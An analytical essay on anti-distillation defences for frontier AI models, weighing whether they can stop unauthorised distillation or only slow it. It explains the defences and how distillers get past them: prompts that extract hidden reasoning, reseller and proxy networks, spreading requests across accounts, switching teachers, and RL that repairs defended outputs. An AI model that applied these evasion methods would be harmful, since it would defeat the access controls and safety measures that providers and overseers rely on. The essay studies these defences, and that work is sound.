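# Can anti-distillation measures prevent distillation, or only raise its cost and extend a lead?

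## What distillation is, and what it would mean to prevent it

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Companies often use it to train smaller, cheaper models from their own large ones. But anyone who can put questions to a model and keep the answers can train on them, even without the owner's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of doing this against their rules.

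Developers of leading models have responded with technical and legal countermeasures. People disagree about whether these can stop distillation or only make it slower and more expensive, and about whether the delay is worth having.

### From prompts to a trained student

The leading commercial models run on their developers' servers. Customers reach them through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets a customer's software send text, called a prompt, and receive a response. A distiller, the person or company that collects a teacher's outputs to train a student, uses the same connection.

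The distiller begins by assembling prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as competition mathematics or fixing bugs in code. It sends them to the teacher and stores the responses. It filters out wrong or repetitive answers, sometimes using a second model to score them. Then it trains the student to reproduce the rest, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. A capable distiller would probably go on to reinforcement learning (RL), as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. In RL, the student attempts problems and the training makes its successful answers more likely.

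A November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, described a small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and compiled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

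The teacher's developer can see only part of this work. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) measure a distiller's budget only by the number of distinct prompts it has and the number of API calls it makes. They don't count filtering, cleaning and training, which all take place on the distiller's own machines. The developer can refuse a request, charge for it or change the response, but once the response is sent, the developer has no technical control over what the distiller does with the text.

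### Two ways to train the student

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. A student model can learn from those probabilities or from the resulting text.

Learning from the probabilities is the older idea, and the one that gave distillation its name. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked with classifiers of images and speech. Write q(k) for the probability that the teacher gives to option k and p(k) for the student's. Training then minimises

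loss = − Σ q(k) · log p(k), summed over all options k.

For a language model, the options are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the sum is computed at every position in the text. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The gain over ordinary training comes from the probabilities the teacher assigns to the wrong options, which a plain label such as "this is a 2" leaves out. For example, a teacher shown a handwritten 2 may assign a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7, and the reverse for another 2.

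Probabilities so small barely move the loss, so Hinton and colleagues flattened them first. A network computes a raw score z for each option, and they divided the scores by a "temperature" T before converting them:

q(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum over all options j.

At T = 1 this is the normal output, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

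Learning from the text needs no access to the probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had a large translation model translate the training sentences and then trained a small model on those translations as if a person had written them. For a prompt x and a teacher's response y made up of tokens y(1), y(2) and so on, the loss is

loss = − log p(y | x) = − Σ log p(y(j) | x, y(1) … y(j−1)), summed over positions j.

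Distillation makes a student model more likely to write what its teacher model wrote. In one study, the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

The two objectives are closely related. Kim and Rush point out in a footnote that matching the teacher's probabilities over whole responses means minimising the average of − log p(y | x) over responses sampled from the teacher. A distiller who collects enough samples therefore approximates the same target without seeing any probabilities. Hinton and colleagues observe that probabilities usually carry far more information per training case than labels alone, so a student trained on them can learn from fewer cases. Withholding probabilities makes distillation need more data but does not prevent it.

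Outsiders get almost nothing but text from a model's API. Libon and colleagues note that many providers have restricted access to token probabilities because they help outsiders extract a model, though a few APIs still return them, sometimes only for the most likely tokens. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the language-model research newsletter Interconnects, therefore slightly overstates the limits when it says that distillation in Hinton's sense is impossible through an API because the interface does not return the right information. The essay also argues that what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data.

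Distillers can also store the teacher's text and reuse it. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) classes this kind of training as "offline", meaning that the teacher runs once over the prompts and the student trains on the stored results. A former Alibaba engineer similarly told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly. A developer who bans a distiller's account cannot take back the responses the distiller has already saved.

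### What a distiller can take

Final answers, such as a translation, a solved equation or a working function, are the simplest material for distillation. They show the student what to produce but little about how to get there.

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working on a problem, shows more than the final answer because it breaks the problem into steps that a student can imitate. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls traces a prime target. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini models return only a summary of the trace, so distillers look for ways around the summary. One way is to have the model write a new explanation after it has answered. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese developers of such attacks, described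 prompts from DeepSeek that had Claude set out step by step the reasoning behind a completed answer.

Tool-use transcripts record a model's work over many steps as it searches files, runs code, reads the error and tries again. They matter more as companies sell models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic said the three companies had targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding.

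A teacher can also supply grades. The student writes its own answers, the teacher scores them against a rubric, and RL makes the high-scoring answers more likely. None of the teacher's prose has to enter the student's training data, so a defence that hides reasoning or changes the wording of answers may leave this route open. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had also used Claude in this way. It added that distillers sometimes want only questions from the teacher, and generate tens of thousands of tasks for a student to practise on.

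The word "distillation" has broadened to cover all of this, as Sokhansanj (2026) observes in the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. That is one reason estimates of how much distillation matters differ so widely.

### Permission

Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic's post calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Interconnects credits distillation inside Anthropic for much of the strength of an earlier Claude Sonnet, which for a time outperformed the larger Opus line. The Frontier Model Forum also counts distillation from an open model as authorised if the model's licence allows it.

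The dispute is over distillation without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Training on outputs in breach of such terms, or on outputs obtained by evading access rules, is unauthorised distillation, which the developers call "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack". The distinction between authorised and unauthorised distillation is less clear in practice than in the contracts. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other. Chinese officials have defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique.

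### Four kinds of defence

A developer can alter the outputs so that they remain usable for customers but a student model learns less from them. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, makes the teacher more likely to choose words that are predicted to harm a student's training.

It can hide the reasoning, by returning a summary of the trace or nothing at all.

A company can control access through identity checks, limits on how much each account may request, software that looks for suspicious patterns across many accounts, and bans. Access control also includes sharing what the company learns about a distiller with others.

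It can also take legal action or ask governments to act. Sokhansanj argues that copyright and trade-secret law are poorly suited to distillation, and that breaking terms of service is generally not enough for a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. Using false accounts to get around a ban might be enough. Governments can also impose sanctions, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly threatened in July 2026.

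Libon and colleagues divide the field differently and put watermarks in a separate class. Watermarks are statistical patterns in a model's text that can later reveal that a student model was trained on it. They don't prevent anyone from training on the text, but they can provide evidence for a ban or a lawsuit.

### Three standards of success

A developer can always prevent distillation by no longer selling access to its model. Interconnects mentions that a company could keep its best models inside its own products, but doubts that any leading developer would risk giving up its API soon. The more interesting question is whether a defence can work while the model stays on sale and stays useful. It could succeed in three senses.

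(a) The outputs cannot usefully train a student. Usefulness should be judged against the same student given the same further training without the teacher's outputs. If the outputs still lift the student above that baseline, the defence fails standard (a), even if they help less than they would without the defence.

(b) A distiller cannot get enough of them. The outputs may be excellent training material, but the defence limits how many a distiller can collect. How many are enough depends on the aim. The Shanghai researchers needed a few thousand answers for a narrow project. For training a general model, Interconnects describes 150,000 exchanges as barely an experiment, and gives the example of a 20-billion-token fine-tuning set that a developer could build from a teacher's outputs.

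(c) A distiller gets them later, or at higher cost. This is the easiest standard to meet. Banning a single account satisfies it, so it means little unless the added delay or cost is measured. A delay matters relative to the lead, which is the time between one developer reaching a capability and a rival reaching it. For cost, Libon and colleagues suggest comparing a distiller's budget with its next-best option, such as training a comparable model from scratch. Once distillation costs more than that option, a cost-conscious distiller will stop, and a defence that only raised the price has in effect met standard (b).

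Much of the dispute comes from people answering a claim made under one standard with a claim made under another. When Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its defences made attacks "harder to execute and easier to identify", it was claiming (c). In October it said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). That claim is about supply, so it belongs under (b). Javaheri and colleagues, who say in their title that defences "easily break", applied standard (a) by testing whether a student can still learn from defended outputs once a distiller has them. Their result and Anthropic's figure can both be right, because the experiments didn't test how hard the data would be to collect, and the figure doesn't show whether the remaining 1 to 10 per cent is enough to train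 on.

The same event can also count as a success or a failure depending on whether one looks at the company protecting its models or the company distilling them. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If the report is accurate, OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to meeting standard (b) for their own outputs, but Moonshot still had models to distill, and its progress suffered only to the extent that the new models were worse or more expensive.

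There are three positions on what defences can achieve by these standards. One is that nobody can prevent distillation of a publicly sold model, because any response good enough to help a customer can also be used to train a student model. Another is that defences are worth building even if they never stop a determined distiller, because making copying slower and more expensive preserves a lead that matters. The third is that even stopping distillation completely would not keep rivals behind for long, because they also make progress through their own engineering, data and reinforcement learning.

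## The case that distillation cannot be prevented

Few people hold this position without qualification. Andrei Zolotarev, a data scientist at the Russian company Reksoft, comes close. He said in Rambler's *Что такое дистилляция и почему ее боятся ИИ-гиганты* ("What distillation is and why AI giants fear it") that nobody can fully prevent distillation of a model with a public API, though a company can still build layered defences. The columnist Thorbecke wrote in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (2026) that fully restricting it "seems almost impossible". Javaheri and colleagues make the narrower claim that response-level defences, which treat each response on its own, are "likely incapable of preventing distillation attacks due to dual-use". David Rosenthal makes the broadest claim in *Distilling The Moat* (2026), on DSHR's Blog. He argues that the "moat" protecting AI companies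 from competitors is very shallow because rivals can copy the parts of a model they want by querying it.

Other sceptics do not claim that distillation is impossible to prevent. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distil.

Three arguments support the claim that distillation cannot be prevented: a useful response is also good training data, outputs get out through too many routes to block them all, and a rival already close in capability needs few outputs.

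### Useful responses are good training data

A distiller with an account receives the same responses as any other customer. Tiwari points out in *Learning or Extraction?* (2026) that a competitor can pay for access, respect the rate limits and keep valid accounts, and still extract what makes a rival's model valuable.

Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher asks a model for the steps for her work, and a distiller asks for the same steps to improve its own model's theorem-proving. Leaving out steps harms both. They add that competition limits how much a company can harm its users, since users would prefer a better model with weaker protection to a well-protected one that is harder to use.

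A defence that spoils some responses may even hurt customers more than distillers, because a customer needs the particular response she asked for, while a distiller needs only enough good ones from a large batch and can discard the rest. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reproduces failures of two earlier methods, in which the model contradicts itself or repeats a word endlessly in the middle of a school maths problem. A short script can find and delete that sort of repetition.

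### A formal version

Proponents make this argument in words. The mathematical version that follows is a reconstruction, and they should not be held to its details.

Take a prompt x. Without a defence, the teacher gives response y with probability p(y | x). With the defence, the probability is p′(y | x). The total variation distance between the two is

e = ½ Σ |p(y | x) − p′(y | x)|, summed over all possible responses y.

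This is the share of probability that the defence has moved from some responses to others. It is 0 if the defence changes nothing and 1 if the old and new responses have nothing in common. Let u(y) be any score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The customer's expected loss from the defence is

Σ p(y | x) · u(y) − Σ p′(y | x) · u(y) = Σ [p(y | x) − p′(y | x)] · u(y) ≤ e.

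The inequality holds because the positive differences in the last sum add up to e, no score is above 1, and the negative differences can only lower the total.

Now suppose a student has learned p′ perfectly, so that it gives every response with the same probability as the defended teacher. Its expected score is Σ p′(y | x) · u(y). A student that had learned p perfectly would score Σ p(y | x) · u(y). The difference between the two scores equals the customer's loss, so it is also at most e. If the original teacher solves 90 per cent of a set of problems and e is 0.02 on each, the defended teacher and the student that learned from it both solve at least 88 per cent.

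For example, *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested a defence that replaces a random share of the teacher's correct responses with plausible wrong ones. Replacing 5 per cent gives an e of at most 0.05, so up to one customer request in twenty gets a bad answer, and a student that copies the teacher perfectly gives bad answers equally often. Jiang also notes that the harm to legitimate users grows in proportion to the share replaced.

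A perfect student's loss equals the customer's under any defence that serves everyone alike, so the bound isn't strictly necessary in that case. For instance, heavy paraphrasing can push e close to 1 while every answer stays correct, and a student that learned the paraphrases perfectly would also answer correctly. The bound is still useful because it covers every possible score at once, including ones the company never thought to measure.

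If a student learns p′ imperfectly and ends up a distance d from it, the student's loss relative to p is at most e + d. A company that wants to keep its customers must keep their loss small, so its best hope for a defence is to increase d by making the altered responses harder to learn from than the originals.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, analyse a closely related problem. They let the teacher change its responses only up to a limit ε, which they measure by KL divergence, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A known result, Pinsker's inequality, then keeps the average total variation distance below √(ε/2). Their student is more active than the one above: it gives more weight in training to responses with a higher value v(x, y), meaning the ones that help it most. For a given v, they prove that each side's best reply to the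 other has a simple form:

teacher's defended responses ∝ original probabilities × exp(−λ · v)

student's training weights ∝ defended probabilities × exp(η · v)

Here λ and η depend on how far each side may depart from what it started with. Substituting the first line into the second gives original probabilities × exp((η − λ) · v). When η equals λ, the student has undone the defence completely. In practice, this would require a good estimate of v and enough responses to include the valuable ones that the defence had made rare. The defence might therefore fail to protect the outputs but still force the distiller to send many more requests. Allouah and colleagues conclude from their experiments that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop", which is a weaker claim than that it cannot be stopped.

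The dual-use argument therefore shows that a defence cannot meet standard (a), that the outputs cannot usefully train a student, if it gives everyone the same useful responses and the student learns well. The argument does not rule out meeting standards (b) and (c), because its derivation assumes that the distiller can get as many responses as it needs and ignores what they cost.

### Where the proof stops

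Real students learn imperfectly because they have limited capacity and a limited number of examples, so two sets of responses that are equally good for a reader can differ as training material. Defenders try to exploit this difference. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines the goal formally. A method that rewrites each of the teacher's responses succeeds if the rewritten responses remain as accurate as the originals but produce a worse student when used for training. This would be impossible with a perfect student, but partial success is possible with real ones. Libon and colleagues report that antidistillation sampling lowered a student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by about 20 per cent. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, even propose a "calibration knob" for how easily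 others can distil a model.

Distillation can fail even when nobody is trying to prevent it. According to Interconnects, researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse. But a defence that relies on this effect must still work after the distiller responds, for example by filtering the data or training the student further. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning removed most of the damage from antidistillation sampling at moderate strengths. A 20 per cent loss of accuracy would also do serious harm to customers.

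A company can also withhold material that is valuable to a distiller but that customers don't need, such as the reasoning traces that OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* concentrates on. Someone who only wants the solution to an equation loses nothing if the trace stays hidden. The derivation still applies to the final answers the company does show, because a student that matched the teacher's answers exactly would score just as well on them. But learning to produce those answers without seeing the working is much harder, so this protection also depends on the student learning imperfectly.

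How much a company can withhold depends on what it sells. When Jiang stripped the reasoning from the training responses, a student model's score on competition mathematics fell from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent, but its coding didn't get worse. A working program or a proof already contains most of the method, and a company that sells these has to give customers the whole thing.

Javaheri and colleagues make an exception for defences limited to one domain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity queries, which reportedly stopped a rival from using it to improve its own model's cyber skills. This defence works because Anthropic accepts that honest customers also lose help with cybersecurity. It could hardly accept the same loss for programming or mathematics in general.

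The derivation also assumes that customers and distillers receive the same responses. If a company can tell them apart, their losses can differ. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share f of legitimate requests and misses a share m of a distiller's requests. Even if every flagged request gets a worthless response, customers lose at most f on average, while the distiller gets normal responses to only a share m of its requests. With f at 0.1 per cent and m at 10 per cent, customers lose at most one part in a thousand, and the distiller has to send ten times as many requests for the same data. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) reports that Fable 5 does something similar, hiding how it reached its answer and being deliberately unhelpful when faced with an apparent distillation attempt.

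Jiang objects that a distillation query is "indistinguishable from a legitimate one" from the API's side. This is often true of a single query. Javaheri and colleagues agree that one request reveals little, but they expect a set of related requests to be easier to recognise, so they recommend work on batch-level defences.

An American court made a similar distinction for web scraping. In *Compulife v. Newman*, which Tiwari discusses, the defendants had hired a hacker to copy 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up any single quote, but the court reasoned that using a bot to collect more than a person could by hand might be improper. Tiwari cautions that judges would have to extend this reasoning to cover distillation, particularly when a customer stays within the access it has paid for.

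A company can therefore tell a distiller from a customer by the number of requests, even when their individual requests look alike. This works only if the company can link the distiller's requests to one another.

### Too many routes to close

Rosenthal argues that a distiller could spread its requests across too many internet addresses for anyone to connect them. His example is a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, that had flooded a Free Software Foundation software-hosting site from about five million addresses. MiniMax, one of the three Chinese developers that Anthropic accused in February 2026, had made over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Spread over that botnet, they would come to fewer than three per address, and most of the addresses would look like ordinary home connections. Raising prices wouldn't help, he says, because each address could stay within a free allowance.

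The botnet example is weaker than it looks. Rosenthal attributes it to an AI company, but the Foundation's Ian Kelling, whom he quotes, wrote only that the goal was likely a training dataset and that he did not know who was behind it. Having many internet addresses also does not give a distiller many accounts. Anthropic traced the three developers' 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. At three exchanges per account, the developers would have needed more than five million accounts. Free allowances also suit short chats better than the long records of agentic work that distillers now want.

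Resellers are a more practical way to hide. OpenAI told a US House committee in a February 2026 letter that Chinese companies were using third-party routers and networks of unauthorised resellers to get around its restrictions (quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). The White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between several methods of access (Formosa Deportiva's *From Silicon Valley to DC, the tech world is suddenly obsessed*, reprinted from CNBC).

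Other routes involve no contact with the teacher's developer. Distillers can buy logs of other people's conversations, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes. They can also use public text. The makers of Vicuna, an early open model, trained it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Contracts do little to prevent this. A company's terms bind the customer who accepted them, and Tiwari notes that a competitor who buys outputs from a data broker may not have breached any contract.

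A distiller can also switch teachers, as Moonshot reportedly did when it moved to Google's and Meta's models. Open-weight models are even easier to use as teachers because the distiller runs them on its own machines, so the developer can't ban its account or hide token probabilities. Tom's Hardware relays a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Techzine describes how DeepSeek-R1, also open-weight, became the teacher for a series of ever smaller models. A successful distiller that publishes its weights can therefore pass on much of what it learned to everyone else, including companies that the original developer had kept out.

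This argument is strong against standard (b), that a distiller cannot get enough outputs, when several good teacher models are available. A company might then guard its own outputs perfectly and still hardly reduce the total supply. Anthropic wrote that "no company can solve this alone", but it concluded that AI companies, cloud providers and governments should coordinate.

The argument is much weaker when only one company has the capability. Rosenthal's version rests on the assumption that all the closed models have what the distiller wants. Until they do, all the resellers and false accounts draw on one company's model, and that company can search its own records for them. Public text and old logs contain little output from a model released last month. A new capability that nobody else sells is what gives a company its lead, so the many-routes argument is least convincing when a defence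 would be worth most. In any case, it doesn't defeat standard (c), because resellers and data brokers charge for their services and a substitute teacher model may be worse.

### Close followers may need less data

The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused already had capable models. Rosenthal infers that they need to copy only the skills their models lack, and that the closer they come to the leaders, the fewer exchanges they need. As evidence, he compares MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with the just over 150,000 that Anthropic counted for DeepSeek.

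The comparison can't support that conclusion. Anthropic counted the exchanges it had detected. That count may differ from the number each company made, and it doesn't show how many each company needed. DeepSeek may have wanted something narrower, or obtained more data elsewhere. Interconnects draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same figure, that it was too small to have mattered much.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* offers better support. It describes copying what a model learned through RL as far cheaper than the RL itself, especially when the student is the base model from which the teacher was trained. That student already has nearly everything the teacher has and lacks only what RL added. Rivals rarely have the teacher's base model, though. Their own models may get similar benchmark scores after quite different training, and a similar score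 doesn't guarantee that one model will learn easily from the other.

A smaller gap also makes useful examples harder to find. If a student fails on 20 per cent of the problems its teacher can solve, and the distiller picks from these problems at random, one response in five shows the student how to solve something new. If the student fails on only 2 per cent, one in fifty does. The student has less left to learn but learns less from each request, so the total number of requests could rise or fall. The distiller can avoid wasted requests by trying every problem on its own model first and sending the teacher only the failures. This works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and less well where judging an answer takes an expert. Later RL further reduces the need for teacher examples. Javaheri and colleagues argue that the examples only have to get a student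 started on harder problems, because RL can then make its successes more reliable.

How close a rival is to the leading models also depends on the skill. Rosenthal says Moonshot's Kimi K3 appears close to them on benchmarks. In a comment under his post, he later quoted a preliminary assessment by the British and American government AI testing bodies, in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. A company in that position may need little help with general programming but a lot with cyber operations.

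If close followers do need less, a company has to hold them to fewer exchanges to meet standard (b), and it can impose less extra cost under standard (c). A cap low enough to stop a newcomer might not stop DeepSeek. Much depends on whether the leaders keep improving. Rosenthal believes their progress is already flattening out, in which case followers would need less help each year. If it isn't, followers will have something new to copy with each new model.

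Even Rosenthal concedes that defences might slow distillers down enough to keep the leading models ahead, though by "a decreasing amount". He doubts that such a lead could justify the much higher cost of those models.

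## The case for defences that only raise cost and buy time

Rosenthal concedes that defences might slow distillers down, which is enough for many supporters of defences. They consider a defence successful if it makes copying slower, more expensive or less complete than a rival's other options.

Wildeford and Bearman come closest to making this case outright in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. They argue that Chinese companies went ahead with distillation because "the expected cost was trivial relative to the value extracted". They recommend identity checks, better detection, tighter regional restrictions and lawsuits against resellers, which could together "significantly raise the cost". They also want the US government to sanction the distillers and the proxy networks that serve them. These measures aim to make distillation cost more than it is worth, and most of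 them leave the outputs as useful for training as before.

Anthropic also claims to reduce distillation rather than prevent it. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a 90 to 99 per cent reduction, which still leaves distillers with some data. Its August risk report made more modest claims. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic trained models on transcripts from its service and found that two of its defences clearly reduced what a student model gained in agentic coding and cyber tasks. Results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass.

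OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Enforcement on that scale every week means that distillers keep coming back. The Frontier Model Forum says that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can obtain and how much computing power it has for training. Limiting the number of outputs should therefore help, though the Forum doesn't itself set out raising cost and buying time as an aim.

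### Why they want a lead

One reason for such defences is commercial. Wildeford and Bearman cite data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. The two companies have to earn that back from customers, while a rival that copied part of the result can charge less or give its model away. In its February letter to Congress, quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. Kratsios warned in an April memo that distillers could release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

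The companies gain from fewer cheap competitors. Computer Weekly also points out that they face accusations of taking other people's work to train their own models. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. This weakens their moral complaint, but does not affect whether a delay would protect their revenue.

Another reason is national security. Anthropic says that distillation lets Chinese companies close a gap that US export controls on chips are supposed to preserve, and that the Chinese state could use the copied capabilities for cyber operations and mass surveillance. Wildeford and Bearman expect the damage to compound because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a country that catches up now also speeds up its later research. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, made a similar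 case to a House committee, but conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation accelerates Chinese AI.

These speakers have interests too. Anthropic has long supported export controls, and it uses distillation to explain away Chinese progress that others take as proof that the controls don't work. Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, which wants the government to build up offices to carry out President Trump's AI agenda. In a letter to congressional leaders about the strategic importance of computing power, which OpenAI needs in enormous amounts, the company wrote that the American lead "cannot be taken for granted." In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer described the lead as leverage for commercial diplomacy. OpenAI also used the lead to argue for applying fair use, an exception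 in US copyright law, to AI training. Wildeford and Bearman have no model to sell, and they say they write in a personal capacity.

The companies put most weight on safety. A student can learn a skill from its teacher without learning when to refuse to use it. OpenAI gives the example of someone who distils a model's cyber skills and uses the copy in attacks that the original would have refused to help with. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are targets of distillation, gives only safety and security reasons. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a US government assessment found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

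Wildeford and Bearman also describe a less direct danger. Some developers decide whether to release a model based on its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what is already available. Once a poorly protected copy is on the market, an American company can point to that copy to justify a riskier release of its own.

The safety argument and the companies' commercial interest support the same defences, but they don't cover the same cases. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build a competing model, however safe that model is. If xAI distils OpenAI's models, OpenAI may lose customers, but America's lead over China doesn't change. To limit misuse of open weights, defences must delay the first distiller to publish a capable model, because slowing the others achieves little after that.

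### How long a defence can delay a rival

A simple model makes the cost-and-delay argument easier to examine. It is an illustration, and every number in it is invented.

time to a capability = the smaller of (tokens needed ÷ tokens collected per week) and (time to develop it independently)

Suppose a distiller needs 10 billion tokens of a teacher's output to acquire some skill. It gets 1 billion a week from one provider and 0.5 billion from another, so it needs 10 ÷ 1.5 = 6.7 weeks. If the first provider then improves its defences and cuts what the distiller gets from it by 90 per cent, the distiller collects 0.6 billion a week in total and needs 16.7 weeks. With a 99 per cent cut, it still collects 0.51 billion a week and needs 19.6 weeks.

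The rival also has its own engineers. If they could develop the skill without any teacher in 12 weeks, the rival will have it by then whatever the providers do. The table also includes a harder skill that would take them a year.

| Defence | Tokens per week | Weeks to collect 10 billion | Weeks to the skill, if independent work takes 12 | Weeks to the skill, if independent work takes 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
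| None | 1.5 billion | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| First provider cuts 90% | 0.6 billion | 16.7 | 12 | 16.7 |
| First provider cuts 99% | 0.51 billion | 19.6 | 12 | 19.6 |
| Both providers cut 90% | 0.15 billion | 66.7 | 12 | 52 |

For the easier skill, no defence can delay distillation by more than 5.3 weeks. The first provider achieves that full delay by cutting its flow by two-thirds, and deeper cuts add nothing. For the harder skill, raising the first provider's cut from 90 to 99 per cent adds about three weeks, while persuading the second provider to make a 90 per cent cut adds 35 weeks.

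The model favours defenders in some ways, such as by assuming that they act on the first day. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, traced one campaign back to the first week of July. If the first provider in the example notices nothing for four weeks, the distiller has 6 billion tokens by then. Even after a 90 per cent cut, it collects the rest in another 6.7 weeks and finishes in 10.7 weeks, sooner than the 12 weeks that independent work would take.

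It also treats distillation and independent work as alternatives, when a real company does both. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) describes distillation as a way to speed up or skip certain phases of development. If the two kinds of work simply add up, the rival gets 15 per cent of the way each week by distilling and 8.3 per cent by its own efforts, so it needs 4.3 weeks. After the 90 per cent cut, distilling contributes 6 per cent a week and the rival needs 7 weeks. The delay is 2.7 weeks, half that in the first version.

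Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, also warns that a narrow focus on distillation could draw attention away from other threats, such as hacking and insiders. Stealing the model is a third route to the capability. A rival that steals the file containing a model's parameters has the whole model at once, so slowing distillation then gains nothing.

### Why providers would have to act together

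The second provider matters even more if the distiller can move its requests. In the example, the distiller took a steady 0.5 billion tokens a week from the second provider. If it can raise that to 1.4 billion when the first provider cuts its flow by 90 per cent, it still collects 1.5 billion a week and loses no time. Moonshot's reported turn to Google's and Meta's models would be a case of this. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* likewise points out that Anthropic's figure, a fall on one company's platform, doesn't show that distillers aren't using another's.

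Acting together would also help each company see more of the suspicious traffic. Proxy networks spread their requests across a developer's own API and the cloud platforms that resell its models, so each company sees only part of the activity. Anthropic says other companies confirmed some of its attributions because they had seen the same actors on their platforms. It shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI shares indicators with other model providers. In its February letter, which Mahmood quotes, OpenAI asked the government to work with industry on "norms and best practices" for defence.

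The companies are competitors, so when one turns a distiller away, another can sell it the tokens. Anthropic says it has given up significant revenue by blocking these networks. A company that blocks nobody avoids that loss and still benefits from any safety or security gain the others' blocking produces. Wildeford and Bearman see a similar problem with resellers, which earn money on every request they pass on and will continue as long as that is profitable and the legal risk is negligible. For this reason, Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions as well as better detection.

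Toner prefers measures that would be useful even if distillation matters less than the companies think. Sharing threat intelligence qualifies because it also helps against fraud and cyberattacks. She is more cautious about restrictions on customers, since many such restrictions would probably flag legitimate work and make American products less competitive.

Joint action is subject to the same limit on delay as any other defence. It adds no delay in the table's 12-week column, because the first provider's own cut already achieves the maximum. The case for joint action is strongest for skills that rivals would take a long time to develop alone.

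### What a few weeks are worth

The value of a 5.3-week delay depends on how much the leader improves in that time. If some measure of the leader's capability doubles every 16 weeks, a rival delayed by 5.3 weeks faces a leader that has improved by a further 26 per cent, compared with 7 per cent if the measure doubles only once a year. Wildeford and Bearman's expectation that AI will speed up AI research is therefore central to their case, because the speed-up would make each week of delay worth more than the last.

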